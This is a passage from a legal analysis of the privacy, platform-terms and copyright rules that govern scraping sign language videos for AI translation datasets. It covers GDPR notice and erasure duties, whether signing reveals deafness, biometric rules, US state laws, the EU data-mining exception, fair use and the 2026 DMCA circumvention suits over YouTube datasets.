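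Researchers may skip individual notices if sending them would be impossible or take *disproportionate effort*. The EDPB wants controllers to interpret this exception narrowly. They should consider the number of people, the age of the data, the difficulty of finding contact details and the effect on people of not knowing. Two examples in the scraping guidelines show the difference:

- A developer collects posts by thousands or millions of people, some of them 20 years old, without direct identifiers. Writing to everyone would be disproportionate, and a public notice is enough.
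- A developer collects posts by 5,000 members of a closed group from the previous two years, along with their names and email addresses. It must inform them individually.

The university's project is closer to the second example, at least for the uploaders. If each notice took five minutes, writing to all 1,500 accounts would take 125 hours, or about three weeks' work for one person. The university may not have email addresses for the uploaders, but it could contact them through the platform. The EDPB's research guidelines give the example of a psychology institute that studies public social media profiles, informs the users through the platform and lets them object. The exception would be more likely to apply to an account that accepts no messages.

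People who appear in someone else's video are much harder to reach. The GDPR doesn't require the university to identify strangers solely to notify them, and doing so could mean running face recognition on every bystander. But the university must still publish the information and take other steps to protect them. The EDPB suggests reaching people through places they regularly visit or associations that represent them. For this project, Deaf associations and schools could distribute a video in sign language, along with a page that checks whether an account is in the dataset. A page that checks one account name at a time seems better than a searchable list, which would make the signers easier for strangers to find.

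Researchers who produce new information about people must also tell them about it. If the university's software estimates a signer's gender or hearing status, the notice has to cover those estimates as well as the video.

### Erasure, objection and research safeguards

A signer can object to the university's use of her video for reasons related to her situation, for example because a former partner is looking for her or because everyone in her small town would recognise her. The university must consider her circumstances, but it can refuse if the processing is necessary for a task in the public interest. The EDPB interprets "necessary" strictly. If the objection succeeds, she can normally have the data erased.

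Research has its own exception to the right to erasure, which applies only if deletion would probably make the research impossible or seriously impair it. The board thinks deletion is less likely to do so when a project has many people's data. Removing one signer from a collection of 1,500 accounts would hardly affect a translation system, so the university would struggle to justify a refusal. Refusing would be easier to justify in a study of the only three elderly signers of a village sign language. Some countries, including Denmark, Finland and Italy, have further research exceptions in national law.

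Erasure is much less certain once the data has left the university. The GDPR requires a controller to tell recipients about an erasure unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, as it often will when the data was downloaded anonymously. Datasets collected with consent can have the same problem. Ranum and colleagues released their motion-capture data under an open Creative Commons licence, so a signer who withdrew consent could stop the university from using the data but couldn't expect the university to find every copy.

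The EDPB acknowledges that developers can't easily delete personal data from a model after training. Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026), a law-firm commentary, welcomes this acknowledgement but argues that the board didn't always adjust its requirements to reflect it. That criticism is fair but incomplete, because the difficulty of deletion is also a reason to let people object before training starts.

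In return for these exceptions, Article 89 requires safeguards. Researchers must use anonymous data if it serves their purpose, pseudonymised data if it doesn't, and directly identifying data only if they strictly need it. The EDPB also suggests ethical oversight, confidentiality agreements and secure systems where approved researchers can work with the data but can't download it.

### Does signing reveal deafness?

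Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits the use of special-category data unless an exception applies, and a legal basis is also needed. Health is one of the categories, and the recitals include disability in it. The law therefore probably covers deafness, though many Deaf people don't regard it as a health matter. It is harder to determine whether a video of someone signing reveals that she is deaf.

The Court of Justice has interpreted these categories broadly. It held in 2022 that a partner's name can reveal someone's sexual orientation, and in 2024 that an online pharmacy order for non-prescription medicine is health data, even though the medicine may be for someone else. A video of a woman signing fluently about her years at a deaf school arguably reveals more about her than such an order reveals about the customer.

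Signing on video doesn't necessarily mean that someone is deaf, since many hearing people also sign. In its 2020 guidelines on video cameras, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) wrote that footage of someone wearing glasses or using a wheelchair isn't automatically special-category data, but becomes so when someone uses it to deduce sensitive facts. A wheelchair suggests a disability at least as strongly as signing does. Later rulings by the EU's Court of Justice may have weakened this guidance, but they didn't concern video of people going about their lives.

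A clip of someone signing about the weather is therefore a doubtful case, while a clip with a hashtag such as "deaf life" probably does contain special-category data. Labelling people removes most of the doubt, because researchers who use a model to mark a signer as "Deaf", as in the TikTok-SL-8 pipeline, are deducing the kind of fact that Article 9 protects. The court held in 2023 that Article 9's prohibition applies whether or not the information is correct, and whether or not the company meant to obtain it. A project that needs good signing could avoid the problem by judging how well people sign instead of whether they can hear.

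If Article 9 applies, the university can ask for explicit consent or look for another exception, such as the one for data that people have "manifestly made public" themselves. The EDPB sets a high threshold for this exception. The person must have intended, by a clear action, to make the particular information available to everyone. Researchers should check whether the user chose to make posts public or the platform did so by default. A video blogger who posts about her own life may well meet the test, but an uploader can't meet it for someone else. The EDPB gives the example of a photo that a friend or relative published.

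| Information | Special-category data? | Manifestly made public? |
|---|---|---|
| A blogger states on her public channel that she is deaf | Almost certainly | Probably, if she chose the public setting |
| A person signs about the weather and doesn't mention hearing | Argued | Argued, because she may not have meant to reveal it |
| A teacher posts a pupil signing at a school for deaf children | Probably | No, because the teacher posted it |
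| A model labels a signer "Deaf" when she has never said so | Very likely, even if the label is wrong | No |

Making one fact public doesn't make other facts in the same category public, so a blogger who has announced that she is deaf hasn't published the rest of her medical history. The same rules protect religious beliefs. This matters for JWSign because people who sign Bible translations for the Jehovah's Witnesses very likely share the faith. The publisher posted those videos, so a researcher would need evidence that the signers themselves meant to make their beliefs public.

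National research law may offer a better route. Section 27 of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act lets researchers use special-category data without consent if their interests substantially outweigh those of the people concerned. They still need a person's consent to publish personal data, unless publication is indispensable for presenting findings about contemporary events. German state universities usually come under similar state laws. A project could therefore be allowed to train a translation model on the videos but not to publish a list that could be used to find the signers.

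For private developers, the EDPB proposes some relief based on a 2019 ruling about search engines. It covers sensitive data that a developer scrapes incidentally despite trying to avoid it, and requires the developer to delete such data on discovery. This fits a sign language project poorly, because a team that searches for deaf signers collects that information deliberately. Deleting the data of everyone it found to be deaf would also ruin the dataset.

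### Why face video isn't automatically biometric data

The GDPR defines biometric data as the result of specific technical processing of information about someone's body or behaviour that allows unique identification. An ordinary photograph or video of a face therefore isn't biometric data in itself. Article 9's rules on biometric data apply only if the purpose is to identify someone uniquely. A video of a signer becomes subject to these rules when software converts her face into numbers to recognise her.

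Landmarks result from technical processing of a person's body and may allow identification, but a translation system uses them to work out what someone is signing. On the usual reading, the university's landmarks would therefore be personal data but fall outside Article 9's biometric rule. The same file would come under that rule if another group used it to match signers across videos.

Using face recognition to count signers, as JWSign did, carries legal risk in the EU. The European Data Protection Board's 2020 guidelines on video devices treat recognising an unnamed customer who returns to a shop as unique identification, and grouping clips by face is much the same. An EU university would be safer having a person estimate the number of signers from a sample.

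### The EU ban on scraping faces

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that create or expand face-recognition databases through untargeted scraping of facial images from the internet or security cameras. Clearview's service is the obvious target. The Act exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research.

A sign language dataset normally falls outside the ban because its purpose is to connect signing with words, not to match faces. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on banned practices support this reading, since they exclude from the ban scraping faces to train a model that generates pictures of fictitious people. They also treat a search for a predefined group of people as targeted, which might describe a search for signers. However, a database can fall under the ban even if face recognition isn't its only purpose, according to the guidelines.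 A company that scraped signing videos indiscriminately and stored a searchable face code for every signer could therefore violate the ban.

The same article of the AI Act also bans systems that use biometric data to sort people by race, religion, sexual orientation and a few other traits, but deafness isn't one of them. The Act therefore adds little protection for most people in sign language datasets, and the GDPR remains much more important to them.

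### The United Kingdom since 2025

The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU and amended it with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose main privacy provisions took effect in February 2026. The Act defines scientific research as any research that can reasonably be described as scientific, including commercial work. It also lets people consent to an area of research when the exact purpose isn't yet known, provided this fits recognised ethical standards.

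These changes make research easier to plan, but they don't let a British university scrape whatever is public. The Act introduced a list of interests that need no balancing test, such as responding to emergencies and protecting vulnerable people, but research isn't one of them. Researchers who scrape data must still inform the people concerned unless that would take disproportionate effort. British law allows research with special-category data without consent if the research is in the public interest and has suitable safeguards. Those safeguards rule out research that is likely to cause someone substantial damage or distress, so a signer who had fled an abusive partner would have a strong reason to demand removal.

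### Public information in American law

The United States has no general federal privacy law like the GDPR, and state privacy laws mostly exempt "publicly available" information. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) examines how this legal framework applies to CommonPool, the list of web images that Lee and colleagues searched for refusals. CommonPool's builders blurred faces by default and warned that sensitive data very likely remained.

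The audit found credit card and passport numbers. It estimated that at least 136,000 of the images show résumés and that the blurring software had missed at least 100 million real faces. Users can turn the blurring off, and the file that specifies where to blur also shows where the faces are. By the time of the audit, people had downloaded the DataComp datasets, which include CommonPool, more than two million times.

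Missed faces are also a risk in video projects. Signing videos usually show one large face looking at the camera, so software should do much better on them than on random web pictures. But if it missed the face in only 1% of the 925 frames in a 37-second clip at 25 frames a second, about nine frames would still show the signer's face, and one is enough to recognise her.

Hong and colleagues distinguish between information that is legally public and information that is only online. California's exemption for public information covers what a business reasonably believes the person made public, or what appeared in widely distributed media. It doesn't cover information someone shared with a restricted audience, or biometric information a business collected without the person's knowledge. A résumé leaked from a recruiter's server is online, but its owner didn't make it public. A pupil in a teacher's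 video is in a similar position, although a company could argue it reasonably believed the pupil had agreed.

California's law also applies only to for-profit businesses above certain thresholds. A university could compile a dataset without being covered, while a large company that downloaded it would have to comply. Oregon's newer law has no revenue threshold and covers many non-profits, but has a similar exemption for public information. Hong and colleagues argue, based partly on contextual integrity, that lawmakers should narrow these exemptions.

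When someone found their medical records in LAION-5B, a collection of image links, one of its creators replied that the hosting website was responsible because the creators "are not hosting any of these images". That answer would be weak under the GDPR for a team that had downloaded and filtered the pictures before publishing the links, but it may be enough in much of the United States.

### Illinois and the dataset cases

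Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires private organisations to give notice and get a written release before they collect a "scan of hand or face geometry". It has no exemption for faces that are already public, and people can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. Photographs don't count as biometric identifiers, but courts have generally allowed claims about measurements that software takes from photographs.

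In 2019, IBM released Diversity in Faces, a dataset of about a million Flickr photos annotated with facial measurements. Two Illinois residents whose photos were in the dataset sued IBM under the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act, and in 2020 a federal judge let most of their case proceed. They also sued Microsoft and Amazon, which had downloaded the dataset. Both companies won in 2022 because the conduct at issue hadn't happened mainly in Illinois. The law may therefore do little to protect Illinois residents when researchers elsewhere download a dataset that includes them.

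In a 2022 settlement with the American Civil Liberties Union, Clearview agreed to stop selling access to its face database to most private businesses in the United States. In 2025, a judge approved a separate class settlement that gave the people in the database a 23% stake in the company. That stake was worth about $52 million at the time.

Pose landmarks could plausibly count as a scan of hand or face geometry, since they trace the shape of both. The best defence is *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024), which involved a man who didn't use Facebook but whose friends had posted photos of him there. A federal appeals court ruled that the numbers Facebook had computed from his face weren't covered because they couldn't identify him. A dataset builder relying on this ruling would have to show that signers' landmarks can't identify them either, which the experiments on movement make difficult.

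The Illinois law does not apply to many universities. It excludes state and local government bodies, and federal judges have dismissed claims against several private universities under an exemption for financial institutions, because the universities handle student loans.

Since January 2026, Texas law has not counted a picture on the internet as consent to biometric collection unless the person shown made it public, so someone else's upload doesn't establish a signer's consent. But the same amendment exempts AI development unless the system is for identifying particular people, so the rule would rarely help someone in a translation dataset.

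### Children

European law gives children's interests more weight than adults' in the balancing test. The EDPB advises scrapers to leave out sites and social networks that are mainly for minors. It doesn't say how this applies to a platform such as TikTok, which many teenagers and many adults use. The university could exclude tags for school classes and remove any video that seems to show a child. Someone would have to watch the videos to do this well, since software that guesses ages makes mistakes and creates more information about the people it examines.

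The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, the main American law on children's online privacy, covers websites and apps that collect information from children under 13. A researcher who downloads a parent's video isn't collecting it from the child, so the law generally doesn't apply. California requires consent before a business sells the personal information of anyone under 16, and Oregon treats a known child's data as sensitive, but both laws exempt public information. If a father publicly posts a video of his deaf daughter's first signs, American privacy law will rarely stop a researcher from using it. In the EU, the researcher would have to justify using the video even if the father was happy for anyone to watch it.

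## What platform terms and copyright law allow

A researcher who complies with privacy law can still get into legal trouble for downloading a sign language video. The download may break the platform's terms, infringe the copyright in the video or bypass a technical barrier. American law treats these as separate wrongs, and different people can sue over each. None of them normally depends on whether the signer consented.

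### What YouTube and TikTok prohibit

YouTube's terms let people watch videos for personal, non-commercial use. They prohibit downloading unless the service offers it, or YouTube and any relevant rights holders have agreed in writing. They also prohibit automated access, except by public search engines that follow robots.txt and by anyone with YouTube's written permission. Ted Entertainment's *Class Action Complaint* (2026) against Snap quotes both rules as they stood in December 2025. The European version also allows whatever the applicable law permits, which helps universities there. Neither version has a general exception for research.

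Another clause prohibits collecting information that might identify a person, such as a username or face, without that person's permission. This is the only rule that would make a pupil's own permission matter, even if her teacher posted the video. But the pupil isn't a party to the downloader's contract with YouTube, so she would probably have to rely on YouTube to enforce the clause.

TikTok's terms prohibit using automated scripts to collect information from the service. The ban covers all information, so it includes usernames and faces even though it doesn't mention them. Many TikTok videos have a save button, which the creator can turn off, but permission to save a video by hand doesn't extend to collecting thousands of them with a script.

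YouTube's terms ban users from scraping, but Google, which owns YouTube, can authorise its own researchers to do it. Uploaders also give YouTube a licence to use their videos in connection with the service and the company's business. That wording plausibly covers research on sign language translation, although the European licence is narrower.

People outside Google can freely get the list of video IDs for YouTube-ASL, but YouTube's terms still prohibit downloading the videos, and the list is of little use without them. They could argue that Google invites downloading by publishing the list. That seems a fair reply to a complaint from YouTube, but not to one from an uploader, because the licence that uploaders give to other users includes no right to use a video independently of YouTube, as Ted Entertainment points out.

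### Official access for researchers

YouTube and TikTok both have research programmes that supply information about videos but not the footage. YouTube's programme gives approved academics more access to titles, descriptions, view counts and comments. The rules of its data service prohibit storing copies of videos without YouTube's written approval. TikTok's Research API, which opened in 2023, gives approved non-profit researchers similar information. They must refresh their data regularly and delete records of videos that are no longer available, a commitment that most users of a public list of video IDs never make.

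The TikTok-SL-8 team could have used such a service to find videos by hashtag, but would still have needed another way to get the pictures.

The EU's Digital Services Act gives some researchers a legal right to data from very large platforms, including YouTube and TikTok. Under Article 40, a national regulator can approve researchers to receive data that isn't public. Others who meet somewhat lighter conditions can get public data. Both groups must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and protect the data.

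The research must also concern *systemic risks* in the EU, such as the spread of illegal content or threats to fundamental rights. A study of whether TikTok hides deaf creators' videos would probably qualify, because discrimination is one of those risks. Training a translator probably wouldn't, because the work isn't about risks the platform creates.

If research qualifies under the EU's Digital Services Act, the Act may override a platform's ban on scraping. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly because its terms barred eligible researchers from scraping public data. Two months earlier, the Commission had preliminarily found that TikTok and Meta made access too burdensome. But the right to obtain data to study risks doesn't include a right to publish other people's videos as a dataset.

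### What breaking the terms means in law

Breaking a site's terms is normally a breach of contract, and the platform can respond by closing the account or suing. American courts have been inconsistent about how much the terms can restrict scraping. In *hiQ v. LinkedIn*, a federal appeals court held in 2022 that scraping public profiles probably didn't violate the main computer-crime law. A lower court then found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement.

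Two California rulings in 2024 favoured the scraper. In one, the judge held that Meta's terms didn't prohibit collecting public data while logged out. In the other, the judge rejected X's attempt to use its terms to control the copying of users' public posts, because that would have given X much of the power of a copyright owner over posts it didn't own.

Copying or sharing a protected work without permission or an exception infringes copyright, and the owner can sue even someone who never accepted the site's terms. Bypassing a technical barrier is a separate violation under section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA).

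| | Breach of terms | Copyright infringement | Bypassing an access barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can normally sue | The platform | The copyright owner | Anyone whom the bypassing injured |
| Must the owner register an American work before suing? | No | Yes | No |
| Is fair use a defence? | Generally no | Yes | Disputed |

YouTube creators have used section 1201 against AI companies because most creators have never registered their videos with the US Copyright Office, and they would prefer to avoid an argument over fair use.

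### The EU exception for data mining

European researchers have a clearer right to copy. Article 3 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive lets research organisations copy works for scientific research that uses *text and data mining*, the automated analysis of digital material to find patterns or other information. They must have lawful access to the works, which includes access to material freely available online.

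Rights holders can't opt out of the research exception for text and data mining in Article 3 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive, and contract terms that conflict with it are unenforceable. TikTok therefore probably couldn't use its ban on automated scripts to stop a German university from copying public videos for research, though it could still take necessary steps to protect its network. The exception covers universities and non-profit institutes, but not an institute controlled by a company that gets preferential access to its results.

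A German case about a dataset of image links is a useful precedent for video-ID datasets. The photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, the non-profit that published LAION-5B, for downloading one of his photos to check it against its description. A Hamburg court ruled for LAION in 2024, partly because the dataset was free and served research, even though companies could also use it. An appeals court upheld the result in December 2025. A sign language team that downloads videos to compare them with their captions could make a similar argument.

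The exception allows researchers to copy videos but not to publish the copies. German law lets them share the copies only with a limited group working on the same project and with individuals who check the quality of the research. Researchers can avoid this restriction by publishing only video IDs.

The exception also doesn't cover a company that downloads a university's list. The company would have to rely on Article 4, which allows mining for any purpose unless the rights holder has reserved that right, which for online material is done by machine-readable means. Neither article lets anyone bypass a technical barrier. Under EU law, rights holders are expected to give researchers a way past such barriers, but that is little help to a team that needs videos from thousands of uploaders.

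### Fair use and the suit over ImageNet

The United States has no equivalent exception, so researchers there rely on fair use. Courts consider the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the work's market. The statute lists research and scholarship as purposes that can be fair use, but copying for them isn't automatically fair. In June 2025, two federal judges in California found that AI companies' use of books to train language models was fair use on the facts before them. An academic project has a more sympathetic purpose than those companies did, though other courts don't have to follow either ruling.

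EVOX Productions, which photographs cars, sued Stanford University on 31 December 2024 over ImageNet, an influential AI dataset of labelled pictures. EVOX objects to Stanford's part in compiling and distributing the dataset without licences, and the case survived a motion to dismiss, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Stanford University sued for copyright infringement based on Stanford AI researchers' compilation* (2026). Stanford replied in March 2026 that it had intended ImageNet only for academic research and that its use was fair, according to the same site's *Was ImageNet offered illegally* (2026).

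*Fair Use and the Origin of AI Training* traces training on large collections that include copyrighted works to academic researchers, so the result could affect many universities. But EVOX sells photographs, so it can point to a licence that Stanford might have bought. A learner who posts practice videos on TikTok would find it harder to show that a dataset had damaged a market for those videos.

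A list of video IDs carries less copyright risk than a collection of files. Even embedding, which displays someone else's material inside a new page, is sometimes lawful without the owner's agreement. In August 2026, a federal appeals court found that embedding did not infringe the display right where the embedded copies came from the publisher's own site and the publisher hadn't prevented this. The court warned that embedding won't always be allowed (Copyright Alliance, *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from August 2026*, 2026). In another case, *Richardson v. Townsquare Media*, an appeals court explained how YouTube's terms can act as a licence to embed (IP & Media Law Updates, *Embedded Posts, Copyright Infringement & TOS Licensing (Again!)*).

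Publishing only a video's ID should be even safer, because an ID doesn't display the video. But dataset builders usually have to download videos to decide which ones to list, and every later user makes new copies.

### Bypassing a technical barrier

Section 1201 distinguishes two kinds of barrier. An *access control* keeps people from reaching a work without permission, as a password does. A *copy control* lets them see the work but makes it hard to keep a copy. *UMG Records v. Uncharted Labs, Inc* (2026), a case note by the law firm Loeb & Loeb, explains that the law prohibits supplying tools to defeat either kind, but prohibits the act of bypassing only for access controls. If someone defeats a copy control, the owner can still sue over the copying, but fair use is available as a defence.

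A file that only asks crawlers to stay away, such as robots.txt, isn't a barrier of either kind. In December 2025, a New York judge dismissed a claim that OpenAI had violated section 1201 by ignoring robots.txt (Stein, 2025, *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation*). *Ziff Davis v. OpenAI key copyright litigation ruling* (Sookman, 2025) quotes the passage in which the judge compared the file to a sign asking visitors to "keep off the grass".

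YouTube's barriers are harder to classify, because anyone can watch a public video but YouTube withholds the file. In an August brief, ByteDance (2026) discussed the measures that creators accuse it of bypassing.

| Measure | How it works | ByteDance's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Rolling cipher | Hides the address of the video file until software processes certain information | It protects the file, not the viewing |
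| Session-bound addresses | The file's address stops working after a limited time | Ordinary viewers never notice |
| Proof-of-origin tokens | Each request must include evidence that it comes from a genuine player | They control how software retrieves the file |
| Rate limits and IP blocking | YouTube cuts off a connection that makes too many requests | Only abnormal traffic triggers them |
| CAPTCHAs | A suspicious visitor must pass a test | Some automated visitors never see one |

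ByteDance compares YouTube's cipher to a lock on a cinema's projection booth. It argues that the lock doesn't control access to the film, because the audience can still watch it even though they can't take the reel home. A Massachusetts judge had recently taken a different view in a case against the music generator Suno, reasoning that a DVD's encryption would still control access even if studios gave every buyer a free player. ByteDance replied that an encrypted disc is unreadable without the player, whereas YouTube's cipher scrambles only an address.

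That reply is weaker if an ordinary viewer's browser also has to unscramble the video's address before playing it. The Massachusetts judge inferred that it does and left the details for later evidence. If the judge is right, the cipher fits the statute's definition fairly well, because nobody can watch without a process that YouTube authorises. ByteDance has a better argument about rate limits and CAPTCHAs, because most viewers never encounter them.

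A university could face large damages if courts adopt the creators' reading. The statute allows $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention. A group that downloaded all 11,093 YouTube-ASL videos could owe between $2.2 million and $27.7 million if a court counted each video as one act. A court must waive damages if a non-profit educational institution proves that it didn't know, and had no reason to believe, that it was breaking the law. That will be harder to prove now that several courts have let circumvention claims proceed.

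The Copyright Office can also exempt particular uses. An existing exemption lets university researchers bypass the protection on films for data mining, but the university must own its copies or hold a licence with no time limit. The exemption therefore doesn't seem to fit streamed YouTube videos. The office is reviewing the exemptions again, and Copyright Alliance gives 28 September 2026 as the deadline for comments.

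### How research datasets reached companies

The creators' lawsuits concern general video datasets, but creators could also sue over a sign language dataset. Microsoft Research Asia published HD-VILA-100M in 2021 for research on AI systems that work with video. It lists about 100 million clips from 3,098,462 YouTube videos but contains no footage. Its licence allows non-commercial research, including research funded by a company, but prohibits using the data or results in any commercial product.

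Snap and researchers at the University of California then built Panda-70M, which came out in 2024. According to Ted Entertainment, Snap used HD-VILA-100M as the foundation and had AI write new captions for about 70.7 million clips. (The complaint says that these clips come from 3.8 million videos, which is more than it counts in HD-VILA-100M, so the two totals probably rest on different counts.)

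Ted Entertainment, which runs the h3h3 Productions channel, sued Snap in January 2026 together with two golf channels. They allege that Snap went beyond the academic purpose of both datasets by using them to develop commercial tools that generate video. They say Snap downloaded the footage with the open-source program yt-dlp, using virtual machines with changing IP addresses so that YouTube wouldn't block them. One of the golf channels, Golfholics, found 62 of its videos in each dataset.

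The plaintiffs also argue that every clip requires a separate download and is therefore a separate violation. This is doubtful, since a program can download a video once and then cut it into clips. At $200 per violation, damages would be about $620 million for 3.1 million videos, but $20 billion for 100 million clips.

Piracy Monitor's *YouTube publisher sues Amazon, Apple, OpenAI for allegedly using their videos* describes suits from April 2026 that are similar to the one against Snap, and mentions earlier ones against Nvidia, Meta and ByteDance. The suit against Apple alleges that it used Panda-70M. If the allegations are true, Microsoft published a list for non-commercial research, Snap built Panda-70M from it, and Apple then used Panda-70M for its own video model.

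The creators could have sued the dataset builders. Piracy Monitor suggests they didn't because the lists contain no footage and carry notices limiting them to academic use, while the companies downloaded the videos for commercial purposes. Releasing only video IDs therefore seems to shift much of the legal risk from the builder to the user. If the creators are right, it did not keep the videos out of commercial training.

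### The rulings of 2026

Judges let four of these suits proceed between August and early November 2026, but none of the four companies has lost its case. All four rulings were on motions to dismiss, in which a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual claims are true and decides whether they would plausibly amount to a violation.

On 19 August, Judge André Birotte Jr. in California ruled that Snap must face the creators' claims, according to MediaPost's *Judge Sides Against Snap In Scraping Battle* (2026). ByteDance objected in its own brief that he had treated a restriction on leaving YouTube's authorised streaming system as a restriction on access to the videos.

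On 2 October, a judge ruled that ByteDance must face a lawsuit from YouTube creators over models such as MagicVideo, according to MediaPost's *ByteDance Must Face Suit Over Scraping* (2026). ByteDance had argued that the creators lost nothing when it bypassed YouTube's protections, since it would never have played more than 100 million clips in YouTube's player and watched the advertisements. It had also warned that every creator on a protected platform would become a private enforcer of the platform's security. Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley found that the creators had plausibly alleged that they were harmed and that ByteDance bypassed at least some of YouTube's protections, according to Law360's *ByteDance Can't Shake YouTubers' AI Video Copyright Suit*.

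Apple argued that nobody had restricted access to the videos, as Chawake (2026) reports in *Apple's defense in AI lawsuit*. It also told the court that the creators were suing under the wrong part of the DMCA, according to Law360's *Apple Says YouTube AI Scraping Suit Fails Under DMCA*. Judge Richard Seeborg let the case continue on 9 October, according to MediaPost's *Apple Must Face Suit Over YouTube Scraping* (2026). Law360's *Runway AI Must Face Video Scraping DMCA Suit, Judge Says* reports that by early November, a New York judge had also refused to dismiss a proposed class action against Runway, finding the allegations sufficient for now.

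The legal question is narrower than the ethical one, though Apple's argument resembles the view that posting publicly is permission enough. Even if anyone can watch a video, YouTube can still protect the file with a measure that it is illegal to bypass. If Apple wins because YouTube's measures control only copying, the court won't have decided that the creators agreed to anything.

These rulings are part of a series of decisions that have mostly favoured the party objecting to scraping. In January 2026, a California magistrate judge let a claim proceed against someone accused of ripping YouTube clips for reaction videos, according to Copyhype's *Friday's Endnotes* (2026). In July, a judge dismissed Google's suit against SerpApi, a company that scrapes search results, but allowed Google to refile, as Techdirt's *dmca 1201* reports. On 31 July, a New York judge let Reddit's suit against SerpApi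 and the AI company Perplexity go ahead, finding it plausible that they had bypassed Google's system for blocking bots, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit v. SerpApi LLC* (2026).

The evidence may still favour the companies. Suno had used yt-dlp and a similar program to download audio from YouTube, but the judge in its case declined to decide whether those programs bypass the cipher or get the file by some permitted means. A research group that uses yt-dlp can't yet know whether a court would say it had bypassed the cipher.

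### When a lawful download still wrongs a signer

Even if the creators won completely, most signers would gain little protection. The proposed class in the Snap case consists of people in the United States who uploaded original videos. If a teacher posted a video of a pupil signing, the teacher could share in the damages but the pupil would get nothing. A podcast guest or an interpreter at a filmed event would also get nothing.

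Copyright usually belongs to whoever made the video, and appearing in it rarely creates a claim. A producer paid the actress Cindy Lee Garcia $500 for a small part in what she thought was an adventure film. He then dubbed over her voice and used five seconds of her performance in an anti-Islamic film, which appeared on YouTube, and she received death threats. In 2015, a federal appeals court held that she probably had no copyright in her performance and refused to order Google to take the film down. European law gives performers somewhat more control, but someone chatting in sign language may not count as a performer.

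A teacher who posts a video of a pupil on YouTube can allow others to reuse it under a Creative Commons licence, but that doesn't mean the pupil has agreed. Europe's copyright exception for research lets a university copy the video for research even if both the teacher and the pupil object.

Platform terms have a similar weakness, because the platform can enforce them, waive them or sell access as it likes. Reddit sued SerpApi over posts whose copyright belongs to Reddit's users, as Techdirt points out, and Reddit has its own deal to supply those posts to Google. A platform that blocks scrapers may incidentally protect signers, but only while blocking suits the platform.

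The rules can also prohibit something everyone on screen has agreed to. Suppose a deaf creator gives a university permission to use all the videos on her channel, in which only she appears. If the researchers download them from YouTube with a script, they still break YouTube's terms and may, on the creators' theory, bypass an access control. They would avoid both problems if she sent them the same files from her own computer.
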